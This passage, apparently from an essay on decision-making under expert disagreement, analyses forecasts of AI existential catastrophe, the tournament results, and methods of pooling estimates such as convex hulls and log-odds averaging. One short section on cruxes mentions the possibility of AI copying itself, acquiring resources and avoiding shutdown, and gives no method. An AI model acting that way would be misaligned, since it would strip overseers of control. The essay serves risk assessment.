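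The institute's next project addressed most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI, to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The participants debated mostly on a forum, but members of opposing groups also held about 35 moderated video calls, and AI risk experts answered the sceptics' questions in three sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

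The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of this gap doesn't show how far experts in general disagree. The gap's persistence is more informative. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

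Even the small fall in the concerned group's estimates is partly irrelevant to the regulator. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4. One went from 21% to 18% mainly because regulation in the US and the EU had begun to look likely. The regulator needs an estimate of the risk without new regulation, and this participant's estimate of that may not have changed.

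### What would change the participants' minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. The organisers selected 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and asked for longer forecasts on four.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

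An average like this conceals how much a surprising answer could do. Karger says that the sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. A person's present estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If x is the sceptic's estimate after a negative answer, then

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x,

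which makes x about 0.09%. She expects to learn almost nothing, yet bad news would multiply her estimate by ten. The same arithmetic limits how much any question can be expected to move her. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would take her above 1%.

The two sides were also looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' top questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Evidence about AI that emerges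 by 2030 is unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

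Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this as a sign that both groups might support many of the same precautions. That may be true of safety research, which could still be useful centuries from now. It is less convincing for a restriction on releasing a particular model, which may reduce the risk over the next decade but do nothing about a catastrophe in 2400. The thousand-year figures are therefore the wrong ones to include in the set when judging such a restriction.

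One participant argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high". This is right for precautions with a break-even probability below 1%. If the break-even probability is 5% or 10%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the main figures. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard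 deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
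| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so they give the regulator less reason to prefer the experts than four independent results would. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the experts' probabilities made the outcome only between two and four times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65, which would be a strong reason to trust the experts about AI progress. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

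The more direct test compares people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the regulator can't use these track records to drop either the high or the low estimates from her set.

### Whether the short-run questions are too few or too remote

Defenders of either group can reply that the accuracy study was unlikely to settle the matter. It had only 38 questions. Only a handful concerned AI, and many of the rest were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, which suggests that much of the test didn't require insight into the future.

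The questions were also only distantly related to extinction, as the designers knew. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. Worse, people who disagreed about extinction made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, the results can't show which of them is right about 2100. Karger compares this to trying to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve.

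The reply is therefore right that the test was weak. The test would probably have produced a correlation near zero even if one side were much closer to the truth, so the result doesn't show that the two sides are equally credible about extinction. But a regulator who wants to favour one side still needs a positive reason to do so, which a weak test can't provide.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation of the stalemate. Participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and done so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The pattern in the believers'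 own forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would forecast the same way. Their misjudgment of other people's forecasts is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

Better questions might narrow the gap between estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, arranged so that each answer changes the probability of later events. Several answers together might also narrow the gap more than one would, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react to several at once. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would remove about 40% of the original gap, leaving roughly 14 percentage points on average. Because no estimate can be below zero,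 the higher estimate in each pair would still average at least 14%, high enough to justify a precaution that breaks even at 10%. In practice, ten questions would probably remove less of the gap, because their answers would overlap.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be much stronger evidence for the experts than any single result so far, but mainly for their views on how fast AI develops rather than on how likely catastrophe is. In the 2023 debate, sceptics and concerned participants agreed that AI would overtake humans at most cognitive work this century, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by more than a factor of 100.

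## The convex hull of expert estimates

The track records from the 2022 tournament give a regulator no good reason to drop either the high or the low estimates, so she might keep them all. The standard way to do that is to use their *convex hull*, the smallest set that contains every expert's probabilities and all weighted averages of them. If n experts have probability distributions p₁, …, pₙ over the possible outcomes, the hull contains every distribution of the form

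λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

For one event, the convex hull of the experts' estimates is the interval from the lowest to the highest. For the five invented experts, it runs from 0.0001% to 25%. It includes 10%, which none of them gave, because 10% is a weighted average of two of their estimates, with a weight of about 32% on 25% and the rest on 3%.

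Only the lowest and highest estimates determine this interval. The expert at 0.4% could move to 20% without affecting it. A sixth expert at 40% would widen it, one at 5% would not change it, and no new expert could narrow it. A thousand new experts who all answered 0.4% would lower the equally weighted average from 5.7% to 0.43%, but the interval would stay the same, with its upper endpoint at 25%. A regulator who applies maxmin to the hull therefore bases her decision about the precaution on the highest estimate.

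### Whether the averages matter

Under maxmin, the averages never change the recommendation. An option's expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so for any two distributions p and q,

EU(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λEU(p) + (1 − λ)EU(q).

The right-hand side can't be lower than the smaller of EU(p) and EU(q), so the worst case over the hull is always at one of the experts' own estimates. This holds for any number of outcomes. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (De Vries and Toda, 2026) uses the same fact to choose bond portfolios that do as well as possible under the worst change in interest rates. Its set of probabilities at first contains only distributions that give one change probability 1, but adding every other distribution over those changes doesn't affect the maxmin problem.

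Averages do matter under a more permissive rule that Levi proposed, called *E-admissibility*. It allows any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the set. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give an example with three possible states and two probability distributions, (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) and (3/4, 1/8, 1/8). These are the expected utilities of three actions:

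| Action | First distribution | Second distribution | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | at most 3.375 | 3.125 | at most 3.25 |
| a₂ | 3.5625 | 2.9375 | 3.25 |
| a₃ | 4.375 | at most 2.125 | at most 3.25 |

If the set contains only the two distributions, the rule allows a₁ and a₃ but not a₂, which isn't best under either distribution. Once the set also includes their averages, the rule allows a₂ too, because it is best under one of them. Kyburg and Pittarelli call this unnecessary indecisiveness.

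The regulator could easily face a choice like this. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units, a partial restriction costs 25 and halves the risk, and a complete ban costs 100 and removes it. Expected utility then depends on the probability of catastrophe as follows:

| Option | At 3% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −30 | −100 | −250 |
| Partial restriction | −40 | −75 | −150 |
| Ban | −100 | −100 | −100 |

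The partial restriction is the best option when the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 15%, but none of the five experts' estimates fall in that range. E-admissibility allows her to do nothing or impose a ban if she applies it to the five estimates alone. Applying it to their convex hull also allows the partial restriction. Here the extra option looks more like a reasonable compromise than indecision.

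She can also reach that compromise without averaging. Kyburg and Pittarelli discuss Savage's group minimax rule, under which each expert measures how far each option falls short of the one that expert thinks best, and the group picks the option whose largest shortfall for any expert is smallest. The partial restriction's largest shortfall is 50, for the expert at 25%. The largest shortfall is about 100 for the ban and 150 for doing nothing. Under maxmin, she would choose the ban whether or not the set includes the averages.

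So the dispute about convexity is about decision rules. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is some decision in which E-admissibility permits different options. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana rightly say that replacing a set with its convex hull makes no difference under rules that can't distinguish the two.

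### Several pathways to catastrophe

The hull becomes more complicated when a catastrophe can happen in more than one way. Suppose Expert A gives an 8% chance of a catastrophe from misuse of AI and a 1% chance of one from loss of control, and Expert B gives the same figures the other way round. Both think the two are independent, so each multiplies the probabilities to get the chance of both:

| Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Equal average |
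|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 7.92% | 0.92% | 4.42% |
| Loss of control only | 0.92% | 7.92% | 4.42% |
| Both | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Neither | 91.08% | 91.08% | 91.08% |

A and B disagree about each pathway but agree that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.92%. Every weighted average of their joint distributions also gives 8.92%, so the hull contains only one probability for that event.

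A regulator who instead writes down a separate interval for each pathway gets 1% to 8% for misuse and 1% to 8% for loss of control. If she allows every combination, she must include the case where both are 8%. If the pathways are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that case is 15.4% (1 − 0.92²). Under maxmin, she would take a precaution against both pathways that breaks even at 10%, although A and B would each reject it.

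Overruling unanimous advice like this is usually a mistake, but it may be justified if A specializes in misuse and B in loss of control. The regulator might then reasonably believe each expert on their own subject, a combination the hull excludes. A and B agree about the precaution only because each dismisses the danger that the other knows more about. The regulator also needs each expert's full set of answers to build the hull. Published summaries often give a separate range for each risk, as those of the Delphi study of 24 risks do, so she can't tell from them which answers came from the same person.

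Averaging also fails to preserve independence, even though A and B both treat the two pathways as independent. The equal average gives each pathway a 4.5% chance, so independence would require a 0.2% chance of both (4.5% × 4.5%), but the average gives 0.08%. Someone who adopted the average and then learned that a misuse catastrophe had happened would lower her probability of loss of control from 4.5% to 1.8%. That change makes some sense, because the misuse catastrophe would be evidence that A is the better judge, and A thinks loss of control is unlikely. But if A and B believe in independence because they think the two dangers have separate causes, the average misrepresents their shared view.

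Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that the loss can cost money. An agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that successive tosses are independent. If she takes the equal average of the two extreme cases, she gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails 0.17. An opponent sells her a bet for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one from her for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads then tails. She considers both prices fair. If the coin's true chance of heads is p, though, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

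−250p² + 150p − 12.5,

which is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, positive everywhere between, and highest at p = 0.3, where it reaches $10.

This is weaker than it looks. Averaging the two extremes amounts to believing that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the bets are fair at both values. The agent loses money in expectation only because she also thinks the chance might lie in between, and her average gives those values no weight.

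Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that the hull doesn't preserve independence, but they prove that it preserves Levi's related property, *confirmational irrelevance*. If every expert thinks one event has no bearing on another, learning of the first doesn't change the hull's range for the second. In the example, the range for loss of control is 1% to 8% both before and after a misuse catastrophe. The lost independence also makes no difference to a maxmin regulator, because the worst case lies at A's or B's own distribution.

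Cozman reports in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* that Levi made a similar point, that expectations are not affected when a set fails to be convex. This supports using the hull under maxmin, but not under E-admissibility, Levi's own rule, where the averages it adds can make more options permissible.

### Common ground as a reason for the hull

Levi's main argument for the hull is that it lets people who disagree begin an inquiry without assuming that any of them is right. Two people who hold opposite beliefs about a fact can do this by suspending judgment. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi argues that changing one's prior probabilities without begging the question requires the same neutrality, which a single number can't provide. Someone who moves from 0.4% to an average of 5.7% has adopted a new opinion without new evidence, while someone who moves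 to the interval from 0.0001% to 25% has only stopped ruling out what the others believe. Levi includes the averages because each is a possible resolution of the conflict, which a person suspending judgment shouldn't rule out either.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana add a formal argument. They list conditions that people have proposed for combining opinions, including these:

- If all the experts have the same distribution, the result is that distribution.
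- Combining the opinions and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating first, provided the experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.
- The result for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

Linear pooling fails the condition on updating. In the example with A and B, averaging their estimates and then updating on a misuse catastrophe gives a 1.8% chance of loss of control. If A and B update first, their estimates are 1% and 8%, which average to 4.5%. Logarithmic pooling meets this condition but fails the last one when there are more than two possible outcomes. The hull satisfies all three. Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to several other kinds of updating in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*.

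These results favour sets over single numbers, but they don't favour the hull over a set that contains only the experts' own distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that this smaller set satisfies the same conditions and also preserves independence.

Economists have derived the hull from conditions on how a decision maker values options. In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) suppose that each expert may have a set of probabilities and that everyone uses maxmin, valuing an option at its lowest expected value over their set. They assume that if every expert values an option at least as highly as a given weighted average of their values for other options, the decision maker does too. This condition holds exactly when the decision maker has a set of possible weightings of the experts and values each option at the lowest weighted average of the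 experts' values. If each expert has one estimate and the decision maker uses only the equal weighting, she is pooling linearly. If she allows every possible weighting, she is using the hull. In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2012) shows that ordinary unanimity (if every expert prefers one option to another, so does the decision maker) implies the same family of rules, provided her value for an option depends only on the experts' values for it.

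*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) finds that, under similar conditions, society's set contains only weighted averages of individual beliefs. The hull is therefore an outer limit for the regulator's set, since a higher upper endpoint could commit her to a precaution that all five experts reject. But the theorems give her no reason to include the whole hull, and Crès and colleagues think that doing so may be "a little extreme".

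### Numbers and support

Crès and colleagues explain why with a simple case. If nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4, just as it does if nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. The statistician Robert Nau, whom Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote, made the related complaint that combining opinions in this way can only increase the uncertainty, when one would expect more contributors to make a more precise answer at least possible.

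Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the purpose is to find common ground, and that more people have less in common. They say precision should come from evidence gathered later. This is a good answer for a group of scientists planning research together, but the regulator wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. She is treating the five experts' estimates as evidence, not looking for assumptions they can all share. Stewart and Ojea Quintana say that an outsider who uses opinions as evidence, and considers some of the experts less well informed, should take that into account.

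Counting how many experts hold each view isn't obviously better. As with the 241 language models, a thousand experts who rely on the same argument may know no more than one of them does.

The hull ignores how well supported each estimate is. This seems harder to defend, because the conditions that make the hull attractive also prevent it from using relevant evidence. Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine asking two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is New Jersey or California. One gives New Jersey 85% and the other gives it 90%, but the second professor is also certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Anyone who knew this would ignore the second professor. The hull's range for New Jersey is still 85% to 90%, because it depends only on the probabilities they gave for New Jersey.

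Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, raises a similar problem for the condition on updating. Alice gives a 90% chance that there is no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Somebody who had seen their earlier forecasts would trust Alice less, since she gave only a 10% chance to an outbreak. The hull treats the two alike whether the regulator combines their opinions before or after the news. Likewise, it would not reflect the fact that the tournament's experts underestimated AI progress less than its superforecasters did.

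A regulator who wants to use such evidence can restrict the weightings she allows, as Crès and colleagues suggest. If she caps each of the five experts' weights at 30%, her upper endpoint falls from 25% to 8.5%, and she no longer takes the precaution that breaks even at 10%. With a 40% cap, the endpoint is 11.3% and she takes it.

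## Probability scale or log-odds scale

If the regulator caps the experts' weights, she must choose whether to average their probabilities or their log-odds, a choice she doesn't face with the convex hull. Under a 30% cap, her upper endpoint is 8.5% if she averages probabilities and 2.4% if she averages log-odds. With an upper endpoint of 2.4%, she rejects the precaution that breaks even at 5%. She faces the same choice whenever she averages estimates, measures their spread or adds a margin to one of them.

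### How log-odds work

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3, or 1/3. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 10, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each step of 1 multiplies the odds by ten. When an event is unlikely, its odds and its probability are almost equal, so 1% is close to −2 and 0.1% is close to −3. These are the five invented experts on both scales:

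| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −2.4 |
| 3% | 3 to 97 | −1.5 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −0.5 |

On a base-10 log-odds scale, each step is a tenfold change in the odds. Going from 3% to 25% is about one step, although it adds 22 percentage points. Going from 0.0001% to 0.1% adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it is three times as large a change in log-odds.

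Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five experts' odds. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead gives 0.197% for catastrophe and 93.7% for no catastrophe, which add up to only about 94%. Dividing both figures by their sum makes them total 100% and gives 0.21% for catastrophe, exactly the same as averaging the log-odds. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, first treated the two methods as different and was corrected when a reader pointed out that they give the same result after this step.

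### What depends on the scale

Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change their order, so the panel's median is 0.4% on either scale. The convex hull for a single event is also the same on both scales, because it runs from the lowest estimate to the highest.

Other quantiles are almost as safe, but with few experts they often fall between two estimates, so the regulator has to interpolate. Under one common rule, the panel's 80th percentile lies a fifth of the way from 3% to 25%. That is 7.4% if she measures the distance in percentage points and 4.7% in log-odds, so the choice of scale can determine whether she takes the precaution that breaks even at 5%. With 163 answers, as in the 2022 tournament, the gaps between neighbouring answers are usually too small for this to matter.

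Averages and standard deviations depend on the scale much more:

| | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the average | −4% | 0.003% |
| Average | 5.7% | 0.21% |
| Half a standard deviation above | 10.6% | 1.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 15% | 13% |
| Two standard deviations above | 25% | 92% |

The averages differ by a factor of 27, but the one-standard-deviation ranges have nearly the same upper end. A regulator who used either range as her credal set would take all three precautions under maxmin. This agreement is a coincidence of choosing one standard deviation. With half a standard deviation, she would take all three precautions on the probability scale but only the cheapest one on the log-odds scale. With two standard deviations, the log-odds range reaches 92%, so she would take a precaution that breaks even at 50%, which every expert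 on the panel would reject.

The lower endpoint of −4% is impossible as a probability. It doesn't affect this decision, because maxmin doesn't use the lower endpoint here, but it suggests that a symmetric range describes these estimates badly. A range in log-odds always converts back to probabilities between 0% and 100%.

The choice of scale also affects margins of fixed width. Adding five percentage points to 0.4% gives 5.4%, and multiplying its odds by ten gives 3.9%, so the results are close. Starting from 25%, the same changes give 30% and 77%. A regulator who thinks experts could easily be off by a factor of ten in odds and one who thinks they could be off by five percentage points have different views about how experts go wrong, and they will disagree most about the highest estimates.

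The scale also affects which expert looks like the outlier. On the probability scale, the outlier is 25%, which is two standard deviations above the average, while the other four estimates lie within 0.6. On the log-odds scale, it is one in a million, which is 1.8 standard deviations below the average, while 25% is only 1.2 above. If the regulator drops the estimate furthest from the average, the upper end of her hull is 3% on the probability scale and 25% on the log-odds scale.

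Whether experts came to agree can depend on the choice of scale. During the 2022 tournament, the gap between the median AI expert's and the median superforecaster's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell by about half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds.

### Percentages against "1 in X"

The choice of scale may change the answers people give as well as the average of those answers. Karger et al. asked 912 college graduates the tournament's questions about extinction. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, close to what superforecasters and experts had said.

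The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They showed people ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for a number X such that the chance of extinction was "1 in X". The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. In log-odds, the new format lowered the AI median by 5.8 steps, slightly more than the distance between the most and least worried experts on the panel.

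The experiment changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them mattered. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament disagreed. One expected the string of very rare examples to cause most of the effect, while another thought that the "1 in X" format would lower the answers even with few examples. Showing one group rare examples in percentages and another group common examples in the "1 in X" format would help settle the question.

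A follow-up gives some support to the examples. When the researchers removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says he isn't sure how to read this. These people may have had no idea how small the number was, or they may just have meant that the risk is very low. If they meant only that, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is their probability.

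Examples can also push answers up. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Karger thinks most people have no feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million. He thinks reference points will probably improve their forecasts, but he doesn't yet have the evidence.

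As of that 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be harder to sway, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. But the public's median fell by a factor of about 600,000, so a much smaller effect would still matter. If the new format lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by only a factor of ten, that median would fall from well above the cheapest precaution's break-even probability to well below it.

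The experiment gives a regulator choosing a scale reason to doubt the estimates at both ends of the panel. If percentages make people round up, the estimates of 3% and 25% may be too high, and they dominate an average of probabilities. If people can't tell one in 10,000 from one in a million, the order of magnitude of the lowest estimate is little better than a guess, and that estimate has the most influence on an average of log-odds. Changing it from one in a million to one in a billion would cut the panel's log-odds average from 0.21% to 0.05% and leave the average of the probabilities at 5.7%.

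### Answers of exactly zero

An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single such answer makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other answers are. The tournament had seven answers of 0% for extinction from AI, and any one of them would have had this effect. Averaging log-odds therefore requires leaving these answers out or replacing them.

Published analyses have handled answers of 0% and 100% differently. Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves zeros out of all its averages, even the averages of probabilities, which could include them. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, changes 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, reasoning that people who give such answers mean "almost certain". Bates admits that this is inelegant, because someone who answered 99.9% is then treated as more certain than someone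 who answered 100%.

Suppose a sixth expert joins the panel and answers 0%. The log-odds results then depend on how the regulator treats that answer:

| Treatment of the zero | Log-odds average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.21% | 13% |
| Changed to 1% | 0.27% | 13% |
| Changed to one in a million | 0.06% | 7% |
| Changed to one in a quadrillion | 0.002% | 60% |

Changing the zero to 1% raises the average because it gives the most dismissive expert a higher estimate than three of the others. The rule distorts the results less in Bates's survey, where most answers were far above 1%, but it works poorly for estimates as low as the panel's.

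The problem is worse in the last row, where a sixth expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible raises the top of the range from 13% to 60%. A regulator using maxmin would then take precautions she would otherwise have refused. Each further step down in the sixth expert's log-odds lowers the average by a sixth of a step but eventually raises the standard deviation by more than a third of a step. A set built from log-odds and standard deviations can therefore extend to higher probabilities of catastrophe when an expert with a very low estimate joins.

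On the probability scale, replacing the estimate of zero with one in a million barely changes the result. The average is 4.8% either way, and the range of one standard deviation extends up to 14%. Adding the sixth expert still lowers the average from just above 5% to just below it.

Very small answers cause a milder version of the same problem. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that various catastrophes would kill over a million people in at least one of the next ten years. One scenario was that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. Three forecasters gave 1%, 0.1% and 3%, and the fourth gave "<0.001%". The group's published figure of 0.13% treats that bound as exactly 0.001%. One forecaster commented, "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros." Each extra zero in the fourth forecaster's answer would have cut the group's figure by over 40%.

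The safest way to handle estimates of zero is to summarize the estimates with a median or an upper quantile. A zero then counts only as the lowest answer, so nobody has to decide how low it really is.

### Reasons to average log-odds

The six Samotsvety forecasters put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. They combined these into an aggregate of 9.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, whereas the plain average is 17.3%. A regulator whose break-even probability was 10% would narrowly reject the precaution using Samotsvety's aggregate but adopt it using the plain average.

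One reason to average log-odds instead of probabilities is that errors about rare events are lopsided on the probability scale. If the true probability is 0.1%, an estimate can be too low by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can be too high by almost a hundred points, so the errors don't cancel out in an average. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research by Baron et al. on this "end-of-scale effect", as well as older findings that people overestimate rare events and avoid extreme probabilities. On the log-odds scale, an estimate can be ten times too low as easily as ten times too high, so these errors tend to cancel. But if every expert's estimate is ten times too high, the log-odds average will be ten times too high as well, because changing the scale can't correct a bias they all share.

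The other main reason to use logarithmic pooling is that it meets the condition on updating, which linear pooling does not. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds if they agree on how strong it is. Suppose the panel learns something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each expert's log-odds rise by 1, so the average rises by 1, and the pooled probability goes from 0.21% to 2.1%. The regulator gets 2.1% whether she pools before or after the news. If she averages probabilities instead, she gets 38% if she pools first and 21% if the experts update first.

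*Aggregating forecasts* cites Allard et al. for the theoretical case for the geometric mean of the odds and Satopää et al. for an empirical one. But few questions with known answers can distinguish a forecast of 0.21% from one of 5.7%. If the true chance of each event were 5.7%, about half of all batches of twelve independent questions would contain no event, and in those batches a forecast of 0.21% would score better than the correct one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This supports combining forecasts, but it can't favour either scale because the median is the same on both.

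### Reasons to average probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds* covers the case where one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. But if exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability of the event is ½ × 10% + ½ × 1% = 5.5%, by the law of total probability. If the event would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 55 units, but a regulator who used 3.2% would calculate 32. She would wrongly refuse a precaution that is worth taking whenever the probability is above 5%.

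On this view, the result's dependence on the order of pooling and updating isn't a defect. If one of the five panel members is right and the regulator doesn't know which, the correct probability after the news is 38%. The news was more likely according to the expert at 25% than according to the others, so the regulator should now trust that expert more. Averaging the experts' updated probabilities with equal weights ignores this change in trust, as does averaging log-odds with fixed weights.

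The same reasoning applies to one person who can't decide between two estimates. A Samotsvety forecaster wrote that their estimate for AI swings between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered about taking the geometric average, which is about 2%. If they think each figure is equally likely to be right, their probability is the arithmetic average, 10.1%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. Bates splits an AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen, such as AI being hard to align and then gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the respondents' average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, and their direct estimates of the overall risk average 23.2%. Bates then simulates 5,000 worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. The geometric mean of the odds across these worlds is about 1.6%,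 and in roughly half of them the risk is below 3%.

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes almost entirely from the scale of the final average, though Bates attributes it to taking uncertainty seriously. The computer picks each step's answer independently, so the plain average of the simulated risks must also be close to 18.7%. In about 5% of the simulated worlds, the risk is 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, already more than 1.6%. The 1.6% figure may fairly describe a typical simulated world, but a regulator who used it to calculate her expected loss would leave out most of the danger.

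Bates's advice to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world is still sound. But the regulator may have to decide before anyone knows, and as long as nobody knows, she needs the plain average.

The argument for averaging probabilities also has a weak point, because it assumes that one of the experts is right. With equal weights, the average is always at least a fifth of the panel's highest estimate, however careless that estimate was. Giving a careless expert less weight doesn't bring the average down to the log-odds figure. If the regulator gives the expert at 25% only a 1% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the other four, the average is still 1.1%, about five times the log-odds average.

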